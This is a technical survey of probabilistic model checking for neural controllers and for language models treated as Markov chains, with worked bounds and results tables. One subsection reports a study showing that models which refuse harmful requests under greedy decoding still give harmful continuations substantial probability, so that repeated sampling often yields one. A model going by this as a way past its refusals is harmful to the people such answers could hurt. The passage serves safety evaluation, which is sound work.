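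They tried this on three simple games. The table compares the actual policy with the shortcut and with the highest probability over all policies:

| Game and event | States | Shortcut | Actual policy | All policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: a chicken crosses the road safely | 496 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: a collision within 100 steps | 15,625 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: a collision at any time | 40,960 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

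In Crazy Climber, the policy appears perfectly safe under the shortcut, but the actual policy is certain to collide. This difference is less alarming than it looks because the query has no step limit. If a game can continue forever and a wrong move always remains possible, a collision is certain even if wrong moves are extremely rare. During training, the agent climbed about 76 levels per game on average, so it doesn't usually collide at once. A query with a step limit, like the one for Avoidance, would have measured how quickly the risk builds up.

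These results are exact, apart from rounding, for the games as Gross and Spieker modelled them. The method needs a finite set of states and all the transition probabilities, and a game's rules define both. The Avoidance model still took 22 minutes, nearly all of it to build the chain.

### Cells instead of states

Most physical controllers receive continuous measurements such as speeds and angles, so there are infinitely many states. A grid of sample points could miss failures, so to get a guaranteed upper bound, one can cut the state space into cells and make every approximation in the pessimistic direction:

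1. For each cell $c$, a network verifier determines the set $A_c$ of actions that the network might choose somewhere in the cell. This is qualitative verification, one yes/no question per action.
2. If $A_c$ contains several actions, the model leaves the choice between them open.
3. For each action and each random outcome, the program works out which cells the system could land in from anywhere in $c$.
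4. The model checker assumes the worst action and the worst landing cell every time.

Let outcome $i$ of action $a$ have probability $q_{a,i}$, and let $C_{a,i}$ be the cells it can lead to. The bound for a cell that contains no failure states is then

$$\bar p_k(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i q_{a,i} \max_{c' \in C_{a,i}} \bar p_{k-1}(c').$$

The result is an MDP even though the real controller has a fixed policy. The MDP's nondeterministic choices represent uncertainty about the exact position within a cell, which the model does not record.

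This forgetting can be expensive. Suppose a system stays in the same cell until it fails, and the network might take either of two actions there. One causes a failure with probability 0.02 per step, the other with probability 0.10. Over ten steps, the failure probability is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 - 0.90^{10} \approx 0.65,$$

depending on which action the network takes throughout. If it takes the risky action in just one of the ten steps, the true value is about 0.25, but the upper bound is still 0.65.

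The landing cells cause a separate error. For example, suppose a system moves 0.1 units towards danger in every step, the cells are 1 unit wide, and failure occurs at position 5. From position 0, the system takes 50 steps to fail. But points near the edge of the first cell can cross into the second in one step, and the model doesn't record where in a cell the system is. It therefore allows the system to cross a whole cell in every step and reach the failure after five steps, so the bound for ten steps is 1 when the true probability is 0. Cells 0.1 units wide would remove the error here, but using ten times as many cells along every axis soon takes too much computation.

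### Balancing a pole with a faulty motor

Bacci and Parker developed one of these methods, MOSAIC, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for controllers whose commands are sometimes carried out incorrectly. They tested it on two standard control problems, pendulum and cartpole. In pendulum, the controller pushes a pole left or right to keep it upright, and the state is the pole's angle and angular velocity. In cartpole, the pole stands on a moving cart, and the state also includes the cart's position and speed. Each network has three hidden layers of 64 units. The only randomness is a "sticky" fault that makes the motor carry out a command twice with probability 0.2.

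This problem is easy for a single known starting state. Each of the seven steps either has a fault or doesn't, so there are only $2^7 = 128$ possible runs, and one can simulate them all and add up the probabilities of those that fail. Bacci and Parker need the abstraction because they want a bound that holds for every starting state in a region.

MOSAIC cuts boxes of starting states into pieces on which the network always chooses the same action. For each piece, it computes a new box around everything the piece can reach, once with a fault and once without. Since the new boxes don't have to fit a grid of fixed cells, the system can't jump ahead as in the example with the moving point. But the number of boxes grows with every step. After seven steps, the pendulum model had about 160,000 states, which rose to 225,000 when MOSAIC split the starting boxes with high bounds and tried again. The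 cartpole model had about 75,000. The calculations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cartpole.

For part of the pendulum's starting region, the upper bound is 0, so no combination of faults can cause a failure there within seven steps. Much of the cartpole's region has a bound close to 0. Elsewhere, the bounds are harder to interpret because MOSAIC doesn't compute lower bounds. A value of 0.8 could mean a dangerous starting position or an abstraction that is still too coarse.

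Bacci and Parker prove that the bounds are sound if the equations of motion are correct and faults occur independently at the stated rate. Seven steps is short for these problems, as training episodes could last up to 1,000 steps.

### Avoiding a collision over 40 seconds

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* covers a longer horizon, using fixed cells that are smaller where precision matters. The networks come from VerticalCAS, an open-source system that is related to ACAS Xu and gives pilots recommendations to climb or descend. Each of the nine possible previous recommendations has its own network, with five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs. The inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, and the time $\tau$ until the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. A failure is a near mid-air collision, defined here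 as a vertical distance below 100 feet when $\tau$ reaches 0.

The environment model advances in one-second steps. The intruder accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all, each with probability 1/3. The ownship responds to the previous recommendation, which represents a short delay. After any recommendation to change or limit its vertical speed, it accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

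The first stage splits each cell until the network has only one possible action in it or the cell reaches the minimum size. To save time, the program first runs the network on the cell's corners. If two corners get different actions, the program can split the cell without calling the verifier. This stage took 11 minutes, compared with an estimated 4.4 hours for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

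That dealt with the choice of action but not with the landing cells. During the second stage, the program therefore also splits a cell whenever the cells it can land in have very different failure probabilities. The effect is clearest in a simplified version, in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. The bounds are for 40 seconds before the aircraft meet:

| Further splitting where landing cells differ by more than | Cells | Time | Upper bound |
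|---|---|---|---|
| no further splitting | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| 0.005, and where actions differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Every row uses the same networks and environment, so an upper bound of 1.0 is not evidence that a controller is dangerous. Most of the improvement comes from the landing cells.

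The full model took about ten days on nine processor cores. It gives an upper bound of 0.0605 on the collision probability from any state 40 seconds ahead. If both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. Simulations and a similar analysis of the lookup table that the networks replace gave slightly lower values with the same overall pattern, which suggests the bounds aren't far too high. Early on, the analysis also exposed a mistake in the limits used to generate the networks.

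The collision risk of up to 6% applies to the worst starting state, in which both aircraft are descending fast, and assumes a deliberately pessimistic model of the pilot. It is therefore not a forecast of accidents in real traffic, where a risk that high would be unacceptable. The bound is sound for this pilot model, provided the network receives the true altitudes and speeds.

### Abstractions that also give a lower bound

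In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann group states by the truth values of conditions such as $x + y \le 1$, rather than into boxes. Two conditions give at most four groups, however many states there are. Because a condition can involve several variables, the groups can have slanted boundaries.

The method first groups states by a single condition, whether they are unsafe. In each round, it computes the highest failure probability in the resulting abstract model, which is an upper bound on the real system's. It then checks whether the real system, under the real network, can follow enough of the abstract runs behind this probability from a single starting state. If so, the combined probability of those runs is a lower bound. If not, the method adds a condition that separates the states it had wrongly grouped together,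 and tries again.

The test problems are planning tasks with whole-number variables, such as stacking blocks that sometimes fall onto the table, where too many blocks on the table count as unsafe. The networks have two hidden layers of 16 to 64 units. With 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory for each of 32 cases, the results were as follows:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Finished, failure probability at least 0.95 | 10 |
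| Finished, interval at most 0.04 wide | 6 |
| Unfinished, interval less than 0.3 wide | 5 |
| Unfinished, upper bound still 1 and lower bound below 0.2 | 11 |

One network for stacking four blocks has a failure probability between 0.37 and 0.41, which the program took 18 seconds to establish. A larger network for the same task has a failure probability between 0.17 and 0.19, which took the program about two hours. Both ranges are for the worst permitted starting state. For each of the four networks in a package-transport task, the program established only that the failure probability is at least 0.1.

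Vinzent and colleagues also gave the same problems to five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers, including PRISM and Storm, with the network translated into the model checker's own language. Only Storm solved any of them, and it solved one, in 180 seconds, while the new method took less than 80. This is strong evidence against translating networks this way, but it doesn't show how Storm would perform if an ordinary program ran the network and passed on only the resulting chain, as in the experiments of Gross and Spieker.

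The intervals are sound for a model whose transition probabilities are known. They also cover environment steps that have no probabilities, by assuming the worst outcome each time.

### Replacing a camera with a table of errors

All these controllers receive a few numbers that describe the situation. If a controller received camera images instead, a cell would have to cover every image the camera might take there, in any weather and light, and nobody has a formula for that set of images.

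Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoid the problem by leaving out both the camera and the network. They studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and estimates the aircraft's position and heading from an image. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the positions into five bands and the headings into three, and counted how often the network confuses them on 11,108 test images. For the heading, the frequencies are:

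| True heading | Estimate: left | Estimate: straight | Estimate: right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% | 2,101 |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% | 7,035 |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% | 1,972 |

The Markov chain uses these frequencies as transition probabilities from the true heading to the estimated one. A similar table covers the position, and simple rules describe the controller and the aircraft's movement. The chain has so few states that PRISM analyzes 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds, regardless of the network's size.

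The published tables make it possible to follow the first two decisions by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The controller turns right if it believes that the aircraft is centred but heading left, or that it is left of the line and not heading right. This happens with probability

$$0.842 \times 0.304 + 0.010 \times (0.675 + 0.304) \approx 0.266,$$

where 0.842 and 0.010 are the chances of estimating the position as "centre" and "left". The aircraft is now right of the line and heading right, and a second right turn would exceed the permitted angle of 35 degrees. With the frequencies for this new situation, the second wrong turn has probability

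$$0.339 \times 0.107 + 0.001 \times (0.377 + 0.107) \approx 0.037.$$

The total is about 0.0098. Two consecutive left turns add almost nothing to it, so the model predicts a heading failure within two decisions in about 1% of runs.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a guard that rejects an image if certain values inside the network suggest a large error. The system then takes another picture, and stops the aircraft after a set number of rejections in a row. About 82% of the test images pass. The network is more accurate on those images, and with the guard the same calculation gives a failure probability of about 0.4% instead of 1%.

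These numbers are estimates, unlike the bounds for the pole and the aircraft in flight. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but the program they used couldn't get beyond a horizon of 4 steps in two hours. The intervals also leave out kinds of error that never occurred in the data. For example, the network estimated "right" for none of the 2,101 images with a left heading, but by the $3/n$ rule, the true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.14%.

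More data would reduce these errors, but the model also treats each image as an independent draw from the same distribution. With 18% of images rejected, the chance of three rejections in a row is $0.179^3$, or about 0.6%. But if low sun causes one rejection, it will probably spoil the next two images as well, and the chance of three in a row could be close to 18%. Wrong estimates can also persist. A controller can usually recover from one bad reading, but a reflection on wet tarmac may produce the same error for as long as it stays in view. To represent these correlations, the model's state would need to include the lighting, with a separate table of errors for each condition.

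### Simulating whole runs

Deep statistical model checking skips the abstraction and simulates the system with the network controlling it. Hoeffding's inequality applies to whole runs as it does to single outputs, so 18,445 runs are enough to estimate the probability of a violation to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. The method needs a simulator but no table of transition probabilities, and it handles continuous states without dividing them into cells.

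A VerticalCAS network has fewer than 3,000 weights, so simulating 18,445 encounters of 40 seconds each would take around two billion multiplications, or a few seconds on a laptop. Computing the guaranteed bound took ten days, but it covers every starting state. The cell with the highest bound makes up only about one part in 134 million of the possible starting altitudes and speeds. Randomly chosen starting states would almost certainly miss it, although neighbouring cells probably have a similar risk.

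Simulation is therefore most useful for finding where a policy is weak. Researchers can estimate the failure probability separately for many starting positions and plot the results on a map. On a race track, such a map might show that a car drives well almost everywhere but often crashes when it starts just before one bend. An average over all starting positions would hide this. The map also shows where to train the network further.

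The number of runs needed for each position depends on the policy's failure probability $p$ there, because the variance of a single result is $p(1-p)$. Estimating $p$ to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes roughly 9,600 runs if half of them fail, but only about 1,800 if 5% do. Half-trained policies therefore need the most runs to test to this accuracy.

### How much to assume about the environment

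A method's result depends on the probabilities that the modeller assigned to the environment, whether that result is an exact value, a bound or an estimate. Small changes to these probabilities can change the result greatly over several steps. If the pilot in the collision model responds in the wrong direction 20% of the time, four wrong responses in a row have probability $0.2^4 = 0.0016$. If the true rate is 30%, the probability is $0.3^4 = 0.0081$, about five times as high.

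One remedy is to use an interval MDP, a model that gives a range for each uncertain probability, such as 10% to 30%. The model checker then assumes the worst value within each range. Gross and Spieker report that Bacci and Parker used interval MDPs in 2022 for stochastic policies, whose action probabilities vary within a cell. Ranges can also represent uncertainty about a pilot or a motor.

A modeller can also leave out the probabilities and treat the environment's behaviour as an open choice. This is the safest assumption but often too pessimistic to be useful. In the random collision model, the intruder picks one of three equally likely accelerations every second. If only one ten-second sequence leads to a collision, the collision probability is $1/3^{10}$, or 1 in 59,049. With an open choice, the intruder can always follow that sequence, so the highest collision probability is 1. This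 is appropriate for a hostile drone but greatly overstates the danger from an ordinary pilot who doesn't know what the network will recommend.

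## Networks whose own output is a random sequence

In a collision-avoidance model, the chance events come from the pilot and the intruder, whereas in a language model they come from generating the output. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or symbol) in a fixed vocabulary. A program draws one token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws an end marker. The same prompt can therefore lead to different outputs, some of which may break a rule.

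### Prefixes as states

Such a network already defines a Markov chain. Each state is a prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens written so far. From a prefix $s$, the chain moves to $s$ followed by the token $t$ with the probability that the network gives to $t$:

$$\mathbf{P}(s, st) = P_M(t \mid s).$$

A prefix that ends with the end marker transitions to itself. Unlike the feedforward encoding, this chain doesn't require translating weights and layers, because a program can run the network on a prefix and copy its output probabilities. The chain satisfies the Markov condition because each state contains the whole text that the next token depends on.

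Many programs adjust the probabilities before they draw a token by dividing the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature. Values below 1 raise the probability of the most likely tokens. At a temperature close to 0, the program practically always picks the most likely token, which is known as greedy decoding. Each temperature gives a different chain, so a result for one temperature doesn't apply to another.

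The chain is finite because a network can read only a limited number of tokens at once. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows this for any such network. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a limit of three tokens at once, there are $2 + 4 + 8 = 14$ states. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the paper estimates about $10^{9632}$ possible transitions.

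### Cutting off unlikely tokens

A usable chain must omit nearly all of these prefixes. LLMChecker, the program in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keeps the most likely tokens at each step until their probabilities add up to a threshold $\alpha$ or their number reaches a limit $k$. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state.

In one test, several language models continued the words "The player won because" by five tokens, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $k = 15$. The largest chain, for Mistral-7B, had 260,351 states. Storm computed a probability of 3.65% that the text leans towards male terms and 0.30% that it leans towards female ones. But keeping 80% of the probability at each of five steps may leave only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the total, and even less if the limit of 15 tokens takes effect. The two results differ by much less than the probability that the chain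 may omit, so they don't establish which way the model leans.

The same three researchers, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, took the missing probability into account in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (September 2026). Their program builds the chain one token at a time, and every path ends in one of four absorbing states:

- *Success*: the output is complete.
- *Low probability*: the next token had a probability below 0.5%, or the whole path had fallen below 1 in 10,000.
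- *Truncated*: the output is still unfinished after 20 tokens.
- *Invalid*: the prefix breaks the output format.

Suppose the network gives one token a probability of 0.62 and another 0.37, and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over fifty others. The chain then has one move for each of the first two tokens and a third, with probability 0.01, to the low-probability state. The program doesn't rescale 0.62 and 0.37 to add up to 1, so every path it keeps has the same probability as in the network.

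PRISM then evaluates queries such as `P=? [ F success ]` and `P=? [ F low_prob ]`. The user can also label complete outputs, for example as "ordered" or "misordered" for a manufacturing plan. Another query computes the probability of passing through a "critical" state, where the probabilities of the two most likely tokens differ by less than 10 percentage points.

### What the pruned chain guarantees

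Let $\varphi$ be a property that only complete outputs can have, $P_D(\varphi)$ its probability in the pruned chain, and $P_M(\varphi)$ its probability for the real network. Spieker and colleagues prove that

$$P_D(\varphi) \;\le\; P_M(\varphi) \;\le\; P_D(\varphi) + P_D(\text{low prob.}) + P_D(\text{truncated}) + P_D(\text{invalid}).$$

The lower bound holds because every path in the chain is a possible output of the network and has its true probability. The upper bound covers the worst case, in which every path that the program cut off would have satisfied $\varphi$.

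We can often drop the last term. If no later token can repair a format error, an invalid prefix never leads to an output that satisfies $\varphi$. Suppose 0.90 of the probability satisfies $\varphi$, 0.07 is in the low-probability state, 0.01 is truncated and 0.02 is invalid. The true probability of satisfying $\varphi$ then lies between 0.90 and $0.90 + 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.98$.

The lower bound is much less useful for violations. In the same example, every complete output in the chain satisfies $\varphi$, so the query for complete outputs that violate it returns 0. The true probability of a violation could still be as high as 0.08, because any of the pruned or truncated paths might lead to one. A result above 0 would prove that the network can produce a violation.

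### Manufacturing plans

The main test case is a small network that plans how to manufacture a part. Its input is six features, such as the part's geometry, surface finish and batch size, with 7,840 possible combinations. Its output is a list of operations such as milling, drilling and grinding. The vocabulary has 53 tokens.

The network's developers had released eight versions, trained on between 1% and 70% of the data. With greedy decoding, the versions trained on at least 15% produce the reference plan for every test part. Spieker and colleagues built a Markov chain for each pair of test part and version, 37,554 in total. They ran seven PRISM queries on each chain, which made 262,878 checks.

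In the version trained on 15% of the data, an average of over 9% of the probability ends in the low-probability state. Greedy decoding never selects these outputs, so an accuracy of 100% doesn't rule them out, but a program that samples tokens would produce one in about every eleven runs. Unlikely tokens need only a small probability at each step to cause this. If their combined probability is 0.7% at each of 14 steps, about 9% of runs will include at least one.

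These outputs may be correct, since a part often has several acceptable plans and the chain doesn't follow the pruned paths to their ends. For the 70% version, lowering the token threshold from 0.5% to 0.01% reduced the pruned probability only from 2.5% to 1.9%. Spieker and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.9% to valid alternative plans, but it counts as unknown in their theorem, and they don't report examining those plans.

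### Coverage curves

A manufacturer would also want to know for how many parts the network is reliable. Let $\varphi_i$ be the requirement for the $i$-th of $N$ inputs. The coverage at a threshold $\theta$ is the share of inputs for which the pruned chain guarantees a probability of at least $\theta$:

$$\hat\mu(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[P_D(\varphi_i) \ge \theta].$$

If four parts have lower bounds of 0.97, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.60, the coverage is 50% at $\theta = 0.9$, 75% at $\theta = 0.8$ and 100% at $\theta = 0.6$. The coverage curve plots coverage against $\theta$. Since each $P_D(\varphi_i)$ is a lower bound, the true coverage is at least as high as the computed one.

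The requirement in this study is a rule about order. Each plan must start with exactly one operation that shapes the part, followed by any refining operations and then any finishing operations. The results at $\theta = 0.9$ are:

| Training data | Test parts | Reference plan (greedy) | Probability pruned | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,586 | 47.8% | 86.3% | 0% |
| 5% | 6,272 | 96.1% | 37.1% | 0.4% |
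| 10% | 5,880 | 99.7% | 15.5% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 5,488 | 100% | 9.3% | 57.6% |
| 20% | 5,096 | 100% | 7.9% | 70.5% |
| 30% | 4,312 | 100% | 5.1% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 2,744 | 100% | 3.2% | 100% |
| 70% | 1,176 | 100% | 2.6% | 100% |

The 10% version's coverage is only 25.2% because so much of the probability was pruned. It isn't evidence that this version often gets the order wrong, since the chains contain no misordered plan from 10% upwards. The true figure could be anywhere from 25.2% to about 100%. The 30% version is the first for which the method can certify that the rule holds with probability at least 0.9, though earlier versions may also meet that threshold.

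Spieker and colleagues computed coverage only on test parts, although they present it as a statement about the whole population of inputs. Computing it on all 7,840 parts for all eight versions would have taken 62,720 chains. This would have needed little compute, because a typical chain for a well-trained version has about 16 states and takes less than a second. The test sets also shrink as the training sets grow, so the 100% result for the last version applies to only 15% of the possible parts. The network probably does at least as well on the parts it was trained on, but Spieker and colleagues didn't check this.

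If a violation appears in the chain, the program finds the most probable path to it. It gives each move with probability $p$ the length $-\log p$, so the shortest path has the largest product of probabilities. In the version trained on 1% of the data, the most probable misordered plan for the worst part has a probability of 0.35% and starts with a grinding operation that belongs at the end.

The program can also expand the pruned branches that carry the most probability and check the chain again. Five rounds of this lowered the median pruned probability from 4.8% to 3.5% for the 30% version, but only from 92.9% to 91.9% for the 1% version, where the pruned probability is spread over too many branches.

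The chains also predict what would happen if a program drew several plans and kept one that passed the ordering check. If a single plan passes with probability $P$, at least one of ten passes with probability $1 - (1-P)^{10}$. For the 1% version at a temperature of 0.5, this is nearly 1 for every part. But a plan in the right order can still be the wrong plan. The ten draws include the reference plan with an average probability of 0.56, compared with 0.47 for greedy decoding, and the ordering check can't distinguish it from other plans in the right order.

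### Molecules

The second study applies the method to a network with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. The network writes molecules in SMILES, a notation in which CCO stands for ethanol. It received 200 short beginnings, such as C or CC, and RDKit, a standard chemistry program, tested whether each completed string describes a possible molecule. The chains had 13,150 states on average. Building one took about eight minutes, and checking it took 43 seconds.

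For 90 of the 200 beginnings, the chain contains at least one valid molecule. Averaged over these 90, the probability of a complete string is 24.8% and the probability of a valid molecule is 8.4%, so about two thirds of the probability of complete strings belongs to invalid molecules. Test accuracy can't show this, because it only compares outputs with a reference.

The figure of two thirds applies only to the strings in the chains, which account for a quarter of the probability. The theorem guarantees only that the network writes an impossible molecule with an average probability of at least $24.8\% - 8.4\% = 16.4\%$, and a valid one with an average probability between 8.4% and 83.6%. Spieker and colleagues write that the network never produces a valid molecule for the other 110 beginnings. Their chains contain none, but the pruned paths might, just as they might contain violations when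 the chains do not.

They attribute most of the uncertainty to the 20-token limit. But truncated strings have an average probability of only 1.8%. Most of the missing three quarters must therefore have ended in the low-probability or invalid state, and raising the limit alone would not recover it.

### Harmful answers behind a refusal

Safety tests of language models usually look at only one or a few answers to each request. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer, counting answers it didn't give in the test. For each of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, they built a tree of likely continuations with LLMChecker's pruning rule and had an automatic judge label the results.

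With greedy decoding, none of the four open models that Kapoor and colleagues tested gave a harmful answer. Yet harmful continuations had a probability of 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21.1% for Mistral-7B. If a request has a 21.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in five independent attempts is $1 - 0.789^5$, or about 69%. Kapoor and colleagues also drew 100 answers per prompt and found that the share of harmful ones correlated with the probabilities from the trees.

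The study counts discarded continuations as "unknown", so its probabilities are lower bounds if the judge labels the answers correctly. A value of 0.4% therefore doesn't show that a model is safe. The bounds also cover only the length of text in the tree, so they would miss an answer that becomes harmful later.

Kapoor and colleagues calculate the harmful probability by adding up the probabilities of the harmful continuations. This works because two different prefixes never lead to the same longer prefix, so the chain is a tree and the model checker has no states to merge. Even a rule about the order of events needs no temporal logic, since a short program can check it on the finished text. Spieker and colleagues therefore mainly contribute the pruning rule and its bound, which would work just as well without PRISM.

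### Large vocabularies and long outputs

Without pruning, a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens gives $|V|^L$ outputs of length $L$. Even the 53 tokens of the manufacturing network give about $3 \times 10^{34}$ outputs of 20 tokens.

Pruning removes most of the dependence on vocabulary size. At most 200 tokens can have a probability of 0.5% or more, however large the vocabulary is, and at most 10,000 paths of any given length can have a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more. The chain therefore stays manageable, but its paths may account for very little of the total probability.

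Long outputs remain a problem. If pruning removes 1% of the probability at each step, 82% is left after 20 tokens but only 0.7% after 500. To keep 90% over 500 tokens, it could remove only about 0.02% per step. Any particular long output is also extremely unlikely. If a network chooses evenly between two tokens at every fifth step and is certain at all others, each 500-token answer has a probability of $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. A chain that drops paths with a probability below 1 in 10,000 would contain no complete answers.

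A better search order helps with short outputs. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) always expands the most probable unfinished prefix, and proves that no other order resolves all prefixes above a given probability with fewer runs of the network. The method was tested on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts chosen to provoke toxic text and answers of at most 32 tokens. The average bounds on the probability of a non-toxic answer were 68.4% and 90.8% for Qwen3-4B, and 2.2% and 23.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. The Llama bounds took about 511 runs per prompt, enough to sample only 16 full-length answers.

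The intervals are still more than 20 percentage points wide, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search space grows very quickly for longer answers. A search can go directly to suspicious branches if it only needs a lower bound on the harmful probability, which can prove that a model can do harm but not that it is safe. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out that any explored part of the tree gives a sound lower bound, however the search chose it.

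An efficient exact method for all such networks is unlikely to exist. According to *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025), even computing the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love" is intractable, because it requires summing over all possible beginnings. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that a similar problem is #P-hard, again by translating logical formulas. In the proof, the network first outputs a random 0 or 1 for each of the formula's $m$ variables. It stops there if these values make the formula true, and otherwise outputs one more digit. The probability of the shorter output is the number of solutions divided by $2^m$. For the formula $(a \lor b) \land (\lnot a \lor c)$, which has four solutions, it is $4/8$.

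Sampling avoids this growth, as it does for other networks. An error of at most 0.01 with 99.9% confidence requires 38,005 samples, or about 19 million generated tokens at 500 tokens per answer.

### Spiking networks

Spiking networks also produce random sequences, but their chains don't need to store everything that has happened so far. Each neuron has an electrical potential. At every step, part of it leaks away and incoming spikes change it:

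$$p' = \max\Bigl(0,\; r\,p + \sum_i w_i\, y_i\Bigr).$$

Here $r$ is the share that remains, $w_i$ is the strength of the $i$-th connection, and $y_i$ is 1 if a spike arrives through it and 0 otherwise. The neuron is more likely to fire when its potential is higher, and the potential returns to 0 after it fires. A state therefore need only include the current potentials and spikes, and different histories can lead to the same state. The number of states grows mainly with the number of neurons.

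*A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* introduced CogSpike in June 2026. The program reduces this number with a quotient abstraction, which merges potentials that give the same firing probability and lead to equivalent next states. A naive version would treat strong and weak connections alike, so CogSpike scales the connection strengths, which range from −100 to 100, and rounds them to whole numbers from $-W$ to $W$. With $W = 3$, strengths of 100, 67 and 33 become 3, 2 and 1. The program scales the firing threshold in the same way and rounds it up.

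The table gives the number of states each model can reach. The recovery period is the short time after a spike when a neuron can't fire or is less likely to.

| Network | Original strengths | With recovery period | Rounded, $W = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 neuron | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Chain of 2 | 23 | 246 | 11 |
| Chain of 3 | 275 | 13,180 | 28 |
| Chain of 4 | 6,917 | 362,289 | 88 |
| Diamond of 5 | 1,511 | out of memory | 98 |

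In theory, rounding reduces the number of states by a factor of about 17 per neuron, or nearly 90,000 for a chain of four. The measured reduction, from 6,917 to 88, is only a factor of 79 because the original model never reaches most of its theoretical states.

Rounding can change whether a neuron fires. A single spike of strength 80 should reach a threshold of 80, but after rounding, the spike has strength 2 and the threshold is 3, so the neuron doesn't fire. Rounding can also make a neuron fire when it shouldn't. Two spikes of strength 50 add up to 100, which is below a threshold of 120, but after rounding, each has strength 2 and together they reach the new threshold of 4. Since the errors go in both directions, a probability from the rounded model is neither a lower nor an upper bound for the original network.

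Such errors can occur only in a "gray zone" around the threshold, and this zone narrows as $W$ grows. If a neuron with two inputs should exceed its threshold by 20, $W = 10$ is enough to guarantee that it still does, but a larger $W$ adds states. The largest network tested has five neurons. The developers estimate that PRISM could handle chains of more than ten neurons with $W = 3$ and no recovery period.
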